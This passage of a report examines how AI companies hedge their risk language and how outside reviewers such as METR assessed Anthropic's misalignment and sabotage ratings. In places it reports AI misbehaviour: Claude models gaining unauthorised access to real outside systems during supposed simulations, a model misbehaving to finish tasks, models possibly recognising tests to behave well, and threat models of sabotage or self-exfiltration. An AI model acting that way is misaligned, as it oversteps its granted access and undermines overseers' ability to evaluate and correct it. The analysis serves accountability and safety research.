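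The same effect occurs with dangers. Dhami and Mandel's 2022 review, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, describes people who took more precautions against a climate disaster when the warning used positive phrases. So a reader can assign a surprisingly high probability to "unlikely" and still take fewer precautions. A company that writes "catastrophic misuse is unlikely" may well provoke less demand for safeguards than one that writes "there is a small chance of catastrophic misuse", even if experts at both companies hold the same estimate. Because neither sentence is false, this kind of softening is very hard to challenge.

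Dhami and Mandel report that forecasters who had used the negative phrase "unlikely" for an event lost more credibility when it occurred than forecasters who had given it a 20% chance. The worked example in the theory section is based on the opposite assumption, that a published number would hurt the company more than a vague phrase after an accident. Both could be true, because the experiments measured what strangers thought of a forecaster, while a court would ask what the company knew.

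Readers also consider why a writer chose a soft word. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Bonnefon and Villejoubert asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop insomnia, or "possibly" go deaf, within the year. Both conditions affect about 4% of the French population, but participants typically took "possibly" to mean a 59% chance of insomnia and a 67% chance of deafness.

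The gap arises because some readers take "possibly" as tact. When the warning was about deafness, 60% of participants thought the doctor said "possibly" to break the news gently, compared with 17.4% when it was about insomnia. Those who thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness put its probability at 74%, while those who thought the doctor was unsure put it at 55%. The 295 participants who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions gave the two nearly the same probability, 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

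For a risk report, this implies that readers will interpret the same hedge differently. Someone who expects a company to break bad news gently will take "possible" as close to an admission, while someone who thinks its scientists are merely being careful will not. The first reader's suspicion is reasonable. According to Dhami and Mandel, people who want to spare a friend's feelings are more likely to describe a 50% chance of losing money on shares as "a small probability". The evidence on severity is mixed, though, since the review also cites work in which people judged more severe events to be less probable. A patient's relationship with a family doctor also differs greatly from a regulator's with an AI company.

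Dhami and Mandel describe a "preference paradox" in which most people would rather express uncertainty in words but receive it in numbers. Writers find words more natural and worry that a figure implies too much precision, while readers facing an important decision want something they can compare and check. This gap appears among doctors, weather forecasters and intelligence analysts, and it can arise without bad motives. But some IPCC authors have admitted choosing probability terms to suit policymakers' demand for information they could act on.

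People who use vague risk words can learn to add numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts attached scores out of ten to their probability phrases between 2004 and 2011. The analysts resisted at first because they feared the numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they got used to it.

### When the writer gains by being vague

In the experiments so far, the vague risk words came from scientists, analysts or an imaginary doctor. Economists have studied what happens when the writer profits from the reader's mistake, using laboratory games that closely follow the models of disclosure and cheap talk.

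In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people infer bad news from silence. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a partner or leave the message blank. The partner then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher guess. Senders could not lie, so by the unravelling argument every sender with a number above 1 should have shown it.

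Senders showed the high numbers but often withheld the low ones. Their partners guessed lower when a message was blank, but not low enough. If only senders holding 1 or 2 stay silent, the right guess for a blank is 1.5, and a higher guess rewards the sender for staying silent. Senders predicted their partners' guesses accurately on average, so they withheld low numbers because they expected to gain from it. Partners became sceptical enough only after repeated feedback on the true numbers, which readers of a risk report don't get.

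In *Complex Disclosure* (2022), the same three economists made senders report their number truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. A sender holding a 7 could print "7" or a string of up to 20 numbers that added up to 7. Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and this worked because partners made systematic mistakes with the sums. The economists suspect that some partners didn't consider why the report was complicated, and that others overestimated their own arithmetic.

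The experiment shows that a writer can disclose everything truthfully and still benefit from the reader's errors. It would be unfair to conclude that a very long system card is meant to confuse readers, because a developer that ran hundreds of tests needs many pages to report them, whereas the strings in the game had no honest use.

*Hiding an inconvenient truth* (2011), by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, studied vague wording in a game where two players decided in turn whether to pay into a shared project. Only the leader, who went first, knew whether the project's value was low, middling or high. At the middling value, the pair earned the most together if both paid, but the follower earned more by not paying. The leader therefore wanted the follower to believe that the value was high. When leaders had to name an exact value, they frequently lied and said it was high. When they could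 be vague, they gave exact messages about high values and vague ones about middling values.

Anyone who thought about it could therefore infer the middling value from a vague message. The followers didn't seem to make this inference, and behaved as though they had received no message. They weren't obviously worse off, since both players kept paying and the project succeeded. But they missed what the message implied, much as a reader might miss that a company gives exact percentages for its good results and adjectives for the others.

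In *Spin doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) let senders describe a value with a range that had to contain the truth. This is the closest laboratory match for a phrase like "low", which is rarely false and covers a great deal. Senders chose ranges that made poor values look better, and this worked because some readers took the ranges more or less at face value. More suspicious readers discounted them, as cheap talk theory assumes every reader will.

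The rates of deception in these games would not carry over to system cards. The players were volunteers in a laboratory, mostly students, who played for small sums and had little time for each message. A regulator or a specialist journalist can take weeks, question the company and compare its report with a rival's. But the players had one advantage over readers of a risk report, because the rules told them that the sender knew the true number and gained when they guessed too high.

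## Studies of the wording of system cards and safety frameworks

In the laboratory games, senders gained from vague messages because many readers failed to see through them. To find out whether AI companies write this way, some researchers have surveyed large numbers of public model cards. Others have followed the argument of a few system cards step by step or compared successive versions of the same safety framework.

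### Public model cards in bulk

Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish an AI model for others to download. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, examined about 450,000 model cards that were on the site in July 2024. An automated search found a section on risks, limitations, bias, misuse or similar subjects in only 14% of the cards, and 96% of those sections were identical to a section in another card.

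The second figure comes mostly from developers leaving the template blank, and much less from repeated warnings. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, gives the full breakdown for the same snapshot. Of the 64,116 cards with a risk section, 52,983 still contained the default template, which asks the developer to describe the risks. Only 9,668 cards described any risk, and 2,672 remained after the team removed repeated text.

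The team also looked at a snapshot from October 2022, when 17% of cards had a risk section and the sections with original text averaged 883 characters. By 2024 that average had fallen to 760 characters, or roughly 125 words, while the number of cards had grown fourteenfold.

The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract each risk that developers described in the original sections. Its results matched human annotations 90% of the time on a sample of 50 cards. The final catalogue has 2,863 distinct risks, most of them technical, such as bias or poor performance. Developers seldom mentioned malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of incidents in a public database of AI failures.

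Even a completed safety section may tell readers little. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes sections that rely on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" and leave out which tests the developer ran, what went wrong, and under what conditions. That disclaimer fits nearly any language model, and if the developer has already seen the model generate such content, it also presents a known problem as hypothetical.

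These counts are a poor guide to the companies at the centre of the debate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer their most capable models for download, and they publish those models' cards on their own websites. These cards also differ greatly from those on Hugging Face. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards from nine leading developers, lists the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words, more than 200 times the length of an average original risk section on Hugging Face.

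*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) cites an earlier study of 32,000 model cards as evidence that Hugging Face represents documentation across the whole field. That may be true if every model counts equally, but it doesn't show what the largest companies do. Extrapolating from the most popular open models doesn't work either, because *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient* found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and the depth of its documentation. Cards resembled other cards from the same developer, so a company's habits have to be studied in its own documents.

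### From test results to safety claims

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. ("Eval" is short for evaluation, a test of what a model can do.) He complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported their test results and stated that their models weren't too dangerous, but usually didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion.

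One of his cases is o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Under OpenAI's framework, a model crosses the "high" risk threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of this, so in its view they had not yet crossed the threshold. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as "reaching saturation", meaning scores were too close to the top for the test to be much more use. On the other three, OpenAI's models matched or substantially beat human experts.

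A reader with only these results would probably guess that o3 had crossed the threshold. OpenAI may have had a good reason to think otherwise, since answering questions about a laboratory procedure is easier than carrying it out, and a novice with an expert adviser can still fail in the lab. But OpenAI didn't make that argument or say what result would have changed its conclusion. If expert-level scores are compatible with "on the cusp", it is hard to think of a score on these tests that would show a model had crossed the threshold.

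Stein-Perlman found similar gaps elsewhere. In each of the claims below, the verdict depends on a word or phrase that the company left undefined.

| Model and danger | The company's wording | What a reader would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind), weapons | Doesn't yet "consistently or completely" enable progress through key stages | How often and how far it does help, and how it compares with a human expert |
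| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), biological weapons | "Below the thresholds of concern" | What the thresholds mean and which tests decided the matter |
| OpenAI's models, hacking | Unable to "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level contests | What counts as sufficient, given that one OpenAI model scored 70% |

The Gemini wording gives the weakest assurance, because it would still be true if the model helped a weapon-maker through most stages most of the time.

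He also accused the companies of testing their models badly, which would make any conclusion too reassuring. A Claude model scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it on a set of research tasks, though it had scored 0.51 when METR tested it. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. When outside researchers reran some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, one score rose from 5% to 100%.

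Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples of poor testing because the companies publish too little for a systematic comparison, and he accepts that some of the odd practices may have good explanations. His argument is also dated, because the companies have replaced all of the models he discusses and changed their documents.

In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) read eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outsider could follow the path from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, and then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model did well. Meta wrote that the model's chemical and biological abilities had probably reached its high-risk category before safeguards, and that several layers of safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, so a reader who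 doubts that conclusion knows to look at the safeguards.

Other documents were harder to follow. OpenAI rated GPT-4o's overall risk as "medium" because its highest-risk category, persuasion, was medium. Samadi warns that readers may remember such a label and forget the method behind it. Google stated in its card for Gemini 3 Pro that the model had reached none of its critical capability levels, but put the argument for this in a separate report.

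Samadi praises Anthropic's card for Claude 4 and Stein-Perlman criticizes it, but they were judging different claims. Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out dangerous weapons-related abilities in Claude Opus 4, the stronger of the two models in the card, and gave that model extra protections. A company needs little evidence to say that it can't rule something out. Anthropic also claimed that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the threshold, which takes much more evidence, and Stein-Perlman found this claim unexplained.

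Anthropic's current policy now supplies part of the missing link by requiring each risk report to give the company's reasoning and state whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. But Anthropic also writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide this. It dropped its fixed tests in 2024, saying they might miss new risks or give warnings too early. Those reasons are reasonable, but the change lets Anthropic decide what a result means after seeing it.

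Samadi's reading predates the cards that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in September 2026, so it can't show whether those cards explain how their results lead to their conclusions. In the Astra card, OpenAI limits what readers can infer from the good results by cautioning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. To answer Stein-Perlman completely, OpenAI would also have to name the results that would have led it to the opposite conclusion. STREAM, a reporting standard discussed in a later section, turns such demands into a checklist.

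### What changes between versions of a framework

A safety framework consists mostly of promises, and a company can soften a promise in a new version without making a false statement. The easiest way to catch this is to read a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every deletion and insertion between the two versions.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments, ranging in strength from "must" to "may", through twelve revisions. He counted a change if it altered, for example, what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, or how strongly the wording bound the company.

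| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, Beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |

Over all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. That share falls to about 48% if the 173 entirely new commitments are also counted as changes. Neither figure accounts for importance, so a promise to pause development counts the same as a promise to keep a web page up to date.

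Zhu was the only human to code the changes. A Claude model did the first pass, so an Anthropic product helped evaluate Anthropic, and Zhu reviewed a large share of its decisions. On a sample of fifty commitments, the share of weakenings was 78% and 77% when two other Claude models did the coding, compared with 85% under Zhu's codes. The direction of the result seems reliable, but the exact percentage is less certain.

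Zhu also checked whether companies told readers what they were changing. In 64% of cases, readers could not learn from the company's changelog or announcement which commitment had changed and in which direction, though about half of these accounts mentioned the general topic. Companies failed to disclose this information for 70% of changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one.

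One threshold in Google DeepMind's framework concerned a model "substantially accelerating" AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an illustration. The next version compared the acceleration only with "historical rates" and gave no figure, although the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI's first framework promised to continue giving outside researchers and governments access to its models. Version 2 reduced this to a clause on outside testing that leaves the decision to OpenAI, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the change.

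Anthropic publishes redlines for smaller revisions of its safety framework, which makes the changes easy to check, but it didn't publish one for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu counted 86 changes in that version, 58 of which readers could not have identified from Anthropic's own account of it. One of these removed a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

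None of this proves that the companies meant to hide anything. People who write changelogs tend to record the changes they set out to make and miss other edits. That would explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not why they omit weakenings more often than strengthenings. Zhu thinks this imbalance fits an older theory that organisations display a formal structure to outsiders and say less about loosening it. He adds that changelog writers may just be proud of what they have built.

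### Pause commitments and clauses about rivals

The promise that matters most in a safety framework is the promise to stop. Anthropic's changed as follows.

| Version | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and specified its tests in advance |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept the promise, replaced the specified tests with an overall argument, and allowed six months between full assessments instead of three |
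| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and dropped its plan to define each level's tests before reaching it |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer required its security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Limited the promise to delay to two scenarios that depend on rivals, and added risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Said that it might pause in other cases, and undertook to disclose every redaction |

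As late as May 2025, Anthropic summarised its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" such models without adequate measures. Under version 3.4 of the policy, it "will delay" development in two scenarios. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close behind. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic must match their standard. Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless rival is close behind or if it can't tell, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. In all other cases it "would strongly consider pausing".

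Version 3.4 mostly uses "will" for procedures, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months. It usually uses "should" for safety outcomes, in recommendations addressed to the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. It expects its safeguards against known weapons to meet the recommended standard but "cannot make guarantees".

Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite, version 3.0, as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

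GovAI's analysts had mixed views of Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework. They would rather see a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow, but they worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse. METR's policy director was more pessimistic. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, he called the change further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic AI risk, and feared a "frog-boiling effect" in which danger rises gradually and no fixed line forces anyone to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises several developers for weakening commitments without clear justification, but doesn't include Anthropic among them because Anthropic explained its rewrite.

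Since version 2, published in April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly.

The two clauses have opposite defaults, despite their similar wording. OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place until it has established that a rival has behaved badly, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay applies only once it has established that its rivals are far behind or behaving well. This difference matters more than the choice of verb, because companies rarely know much about unreleased models elsewhere. When they are unsure, OpenAI must keep its safeguards, but Anthropic is not bound to delay. Each company judges the evidence about its rivals itself.

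Anthropic has slowed down despite its weaker wording. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei described the decision as proactive, and the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. In the announcement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He didn't say what evidence would convince it of that.

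A six-week delay is still a weak test of whether a company will keep a promise. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so the pause may have hurt the company less than a long one would have with a rival close behind.

Hedged language can also describe a goal specific enough to check. Anthropic says that the goals in its public safety roadmap are "not hard commitments". Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that one goal was to build an internal method for breaking its own weapons filters that worked at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic set a deadline of January 1, 2027, said that it had "moderate confidence" of success, and reported in October 2026 that it had finished early. Outsiders can check more of this goal than of a promise that Anthropic "will" keep its protections equally robust.

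### Counting hedges by computer

If a change from "will" to "may" is a warning sign, counting hedging words seems an obvious way to compare many documents. The usual method starts with a list of these words. The list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how AI models answer moral questions, includes "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain", plus any form of "seem" or "appear". The study's program matches whole words, so it doesn't count the "may" in "maybe", and it ignores a match if "not", "never" or a similar word appears within the three words before it.

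That list gives a score of zero to several phrases in this report, including "Very low but not negligible", "Catastrophic misuse is unlikely", and Anthropic's "We do not believe it has dangerous coherent goals". "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" also scores zero, because the list contains "uncertain" but not "uncertainty". The list was never meant for risk reports, and a longer one would catch some of these phrases. But *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that detecting hedges depends heavily on the type of text. It also notes that existing work doesn't separate genuine uncertainty from a show of hesitancy, which in a risk report is the difference between a calibrated hedge and strategic vagueness.

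"May" is the hardest word to count because it has several meanings. In Anthropic's policy, it expresses doubt in the statement that some changes to the roadmap "may simply reflect" a better understanding of risk, but permission in the statement that Anthropic "may redact" material for legal reasons. If the program ignores capital letters, it will also count the month in which version 2.2 took effect. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) counted four separate groups of hedges, such as modal verbs and expressions of first-person doubt, to study how AI models defend their moral judgements. Grouping hedges this way doesn't solve the problem, because a program that files every "may" under modal verbs of doubt will still count permissions as doubts.

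Even a program that could separate the meanings of "may" would need to know whether a sentence makes a commitment or describes a risk. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted copies of its publications. That change released the company from a promise. If a developer changed "the model refuses dangerous requests" to "the model may comply with dangerous requests", it would be admitting a danger, but a count of the word "may" would score both edits the same.

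No published study appears to have counted hedges across the leading companies' system cards, so nobody can yet say from counts whether the cards have grown vaguer as models have become more dangerous. The nearest work is on other kinds of document. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 reports from online tools that tell businesses whether they comply with European AI law, and found that the reports often used uncertain or conditional language.

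Campsie and colleagues' collection of cards contains the material for such a study. The researchers would have to label each hedge, by hand or with a tested model, and separate warnings from promises. They could also compare sentences about good and bad results within the same card, to see whether companies save vague wording for the bad ones, as the leaders in Serra-Garcia and colleagues' game did for middling values.

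## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic rated roughly the same danger four times in ten months, and METR reviewed several of the reports behind those ratings, sometimes with access to nonpublic material. This allows a closer look at whether each rating was sound, which counting words across many companies' documents can't show.

### One danger, rated four times

The danger is that a model acting on its own contributes to a catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research or copying itself out of the company's control.

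| Published | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Misalignment in Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", for models up to July 15 | "Low" |

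The October 2025 rating (Anthropic, 2025) covered the risk as of early summer, based mostly on evidence available by August 20. Anthropic argued that the two models had no consistent dangerous goals and weren't capable enough to carry out complicated sabotage unnoticed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that "very low" meant the models posed no "significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". This explanation doesn't define "significant" either.

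In February Anthropic gave a stronger model, Opus 4.6, almost the same rating based on a similar argument. It didn't believe that the model had dangerous goals or could deceive people well enough to invalidate the evidence, and it pointed to monitoring, security controls and audits. By April the company had seen Mythos Preview misbehave to finish difficult tasks. Anthropic judged that this did not make serious harm much more likely, but conceded that the risk was higher than before.

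The August rating also covers Model 2, a somewhat stronger model than Claude Mythos 5 that Anthropic uses internally and doesn't plan to release. The new name for the danger probably doesn't explain the change from "very low" to "low", since Mowshowitz recognised the report's eight routes to disaster from earlier documents. The category is narrower than it sounds because, by his account, it includes only deliberate harm, not sloppy code or honest mistakes. A rating of "misalignment: low" therefore doesn't cover damage that an AI agent causes through carelessness.

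### How the August claims add up

Mowshowitz welcomed the August report's section of definitions. Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it can influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The section also distinguishes known from unknown misalignment, and pervasive from context-dependent misalignment, which appears in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss.

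Every definition Mowshowitz goes through describes a kind of misalignment or harm. None gives a number for "low", "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", although the main argument relies on those words.

Anthropic presents that argument as eight numbered claims. It divides the risk into three parts, each the product of three quantities: how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would not stop. In the claims, Anthropic gives a word for some of these quantities.

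| Source of risk | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Anthropic's claim about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is "low" | Catastrophe is "likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment | "Very unlikely" to exist, if severe | Catastrophe is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown context-dependent misalignment | Expected harm is "low", if severe | Catastrophe is "likely to be mitigated" |

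The other three claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that Anthropic has considered the right threats, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity. It holds whatever the quantities are, and he doesn't know how anyone would work them out. Invented figures for the middle row show that Anthropic's wording fits very different levels of risk. Suppose "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means a 60% chance, so that safeguards fail 40% of the time. If "very unlikely" means 10%, and a misaligned model would cause a catastrophe one time in ten without safeguards, the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or one in 250. If "very unlikely" means one in a thousand, and the model would cause a catastrophe one time in a hundred, the risk is one in 250,000. Even 10% is a normal reading of "very unlikely",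 which starts at 5% on the US intelligence scale.

Anthropic combines four weaker claims to conclude that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Its experience with earlier models and tests of these models' alignment each suggest that it is "unlikely". Its experience with deliberately adversarial training and the training that these models received each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

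Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose someone thinks a hidden problem is as likely as not, and each piece is four times as likely to look reassuring if there is no problem. Four independent reassuring pieces lower the chance of a problem from 50% to about 0.4% (odds of 1 to 256). But if a single flaw could make all four look reassuring, they count as one piece, and the chance is 20%.

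The most obvious such flaw is that a model may recognise tests and behave well in them. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument and says it may be more common than the company believes. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine the tests far more than Anthropic allows, especially if the model were dangerous. The evidence about how the models were trained probably depends less on their behaviour in tests, so the right answer lies somewhere between the two extremes. The report's wording doesn't show where Anthropic places it.

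According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its risk rating to "low" even though it wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". It cited recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the higher rating. The Next Web attributed the increase to uncertainty rather than new evidence.

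That distinction is hard to maintain. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. Mowshowitz objects that nobody at Anthropic noticed until the company searched past transcripts after similar events at OpenAI. Anthropic's claim that catastrophes are "likely to be mitigated" depends on people or programs noticing trouble, so a long failure to notice is evidence against it.

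Mowshowitz would have chosen "low" even if he had accepted every claim, because the argument itself could be wrong. He adds that the total can't be "very low" when the claim about engineered misalignment puts that part of the risk at "low". The published rating therefore reflects both the argument's result and some doubt about the argument, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of each.

### METR's reviews in spring 2026

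In its March review of the February sabotage report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It said Anthropic had presented most of the evidence clearly, but thought several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments. The main disagreement concerned the alignment assessment, the tests meant to reveal bad behaviour. METR worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

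METR's agreement rested partly on events after Anthropic wrote the report. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. At that time nobody knew about a fourth hacking-test case, which Anthropic found only in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates the case to January 2026 and attributes it to an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's statement was accurate because it referred to public use, and the January case might not have changed its conclusion. But a few weeks without a known major incident is weaker evidence when the company can overlook an incident for seven months.

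The May review was harsher. Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research, in which AI systems take over the work of scientists and engineers, as "very low". METR (2026) didn't think the report adequately supported this rating, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

That conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff about how they used the model, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and in a group of 16, one answer is 6%. Even if all 16 had been picked at random and had answered "no", as many as one in six of their colleagues might have said "yes".

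METR also raised a larger problem with the argument. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, and METR replied that AI could speed research up considerably before then, which could also be dangerous.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The rating was therefore probably right but badly argued. An outsider without METR's measurements could not have learned this by comparing the rating with the published evidence.

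Anthropic planned to revise the public version of each report after METR's comments, so METR wrote a second review each time to cover the expected changes. METR recommends the original reviews, which describe the reports as Anthropic first wrote them. Readers who compare an original review with the revised report may find criticisms of passages that are no longer there.

In the summaries of both reviews, METR endorsed Anthropic's ratings in Anthropic's own words and gave no probability. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because METR and Anthropic may have had very different odds in mind when they used the same words, as the members of Kent's board did.

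### More access and more redaction

METR's reviews differ greatly in what the reviewers could see and in how much Anthropic controlled the published text. For the 2025 pilot, METR and Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team saw everything that Anthropic removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked both to comment on the redactions. For the March review, METR received five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) also used public evidence, including its own measurements of the length of tasks Opus 4.6 could complete.

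The October 2026 review of the August misalignment section was much lighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions. The three METR researchers say that after Anthropic's comments they improved some of their methodology and made small wording changes, but changed none of their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

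A veto affects how much a favourable review is worth, even if Anthropic never uses it. The public sees only the reviews that Anthropic allows, so a reader has to consider whether it would have allowed one that rejected the rating. METR had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced its new arrangement for embedded evaluators, and it expected later reviews to have different terms.

By November the terms of review had changed. For its review of the August section on automated research, METR received a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether it had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. With this access, METR disagreed with Anthropic for the first time on a question that matters under the company's policy, judging that the July models had plausibly already crossed the early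 warning threshold. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that its clearest tests no longer showed improvements.

METR had greater access for the companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR printed a table of what it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it. Outside readers therefore had to take METR's word for much of what it had seen in November, whereas in October they could see nearly all of its reasoning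 but METR had seen little.

Anthropic commissioned another review with broad access, from a model. It gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 its internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft of the misalignment section misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew. The model finished in 24 minutes. It noted that it was a Claude model judging an assessment of Claude models, called the section candid and largely faithful, and then made criticisms that Anthropic published:

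- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports", because a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly.
- Some test material had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, though a more abstract account would have been possible.

The model also wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic had not told readers this much about how firmly it held any earlier rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that with more time it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail. A model's opinion of its maker's report is poor evidence that the report is sound, but the specific facts it raised are useful because Anthropic was in a position to deny them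 and didn't.

### Eleven months without the weapons filters

METR's reviews covered sabotage and automated research. The rating that Anthropic later had to correct was for known chemical and biological weapons.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's real-time weapons filters, which it calls classifiers, did not run on the platforms where paid contractors talk to its models and judge their answers for use in training. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic says many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled kind of attacker.

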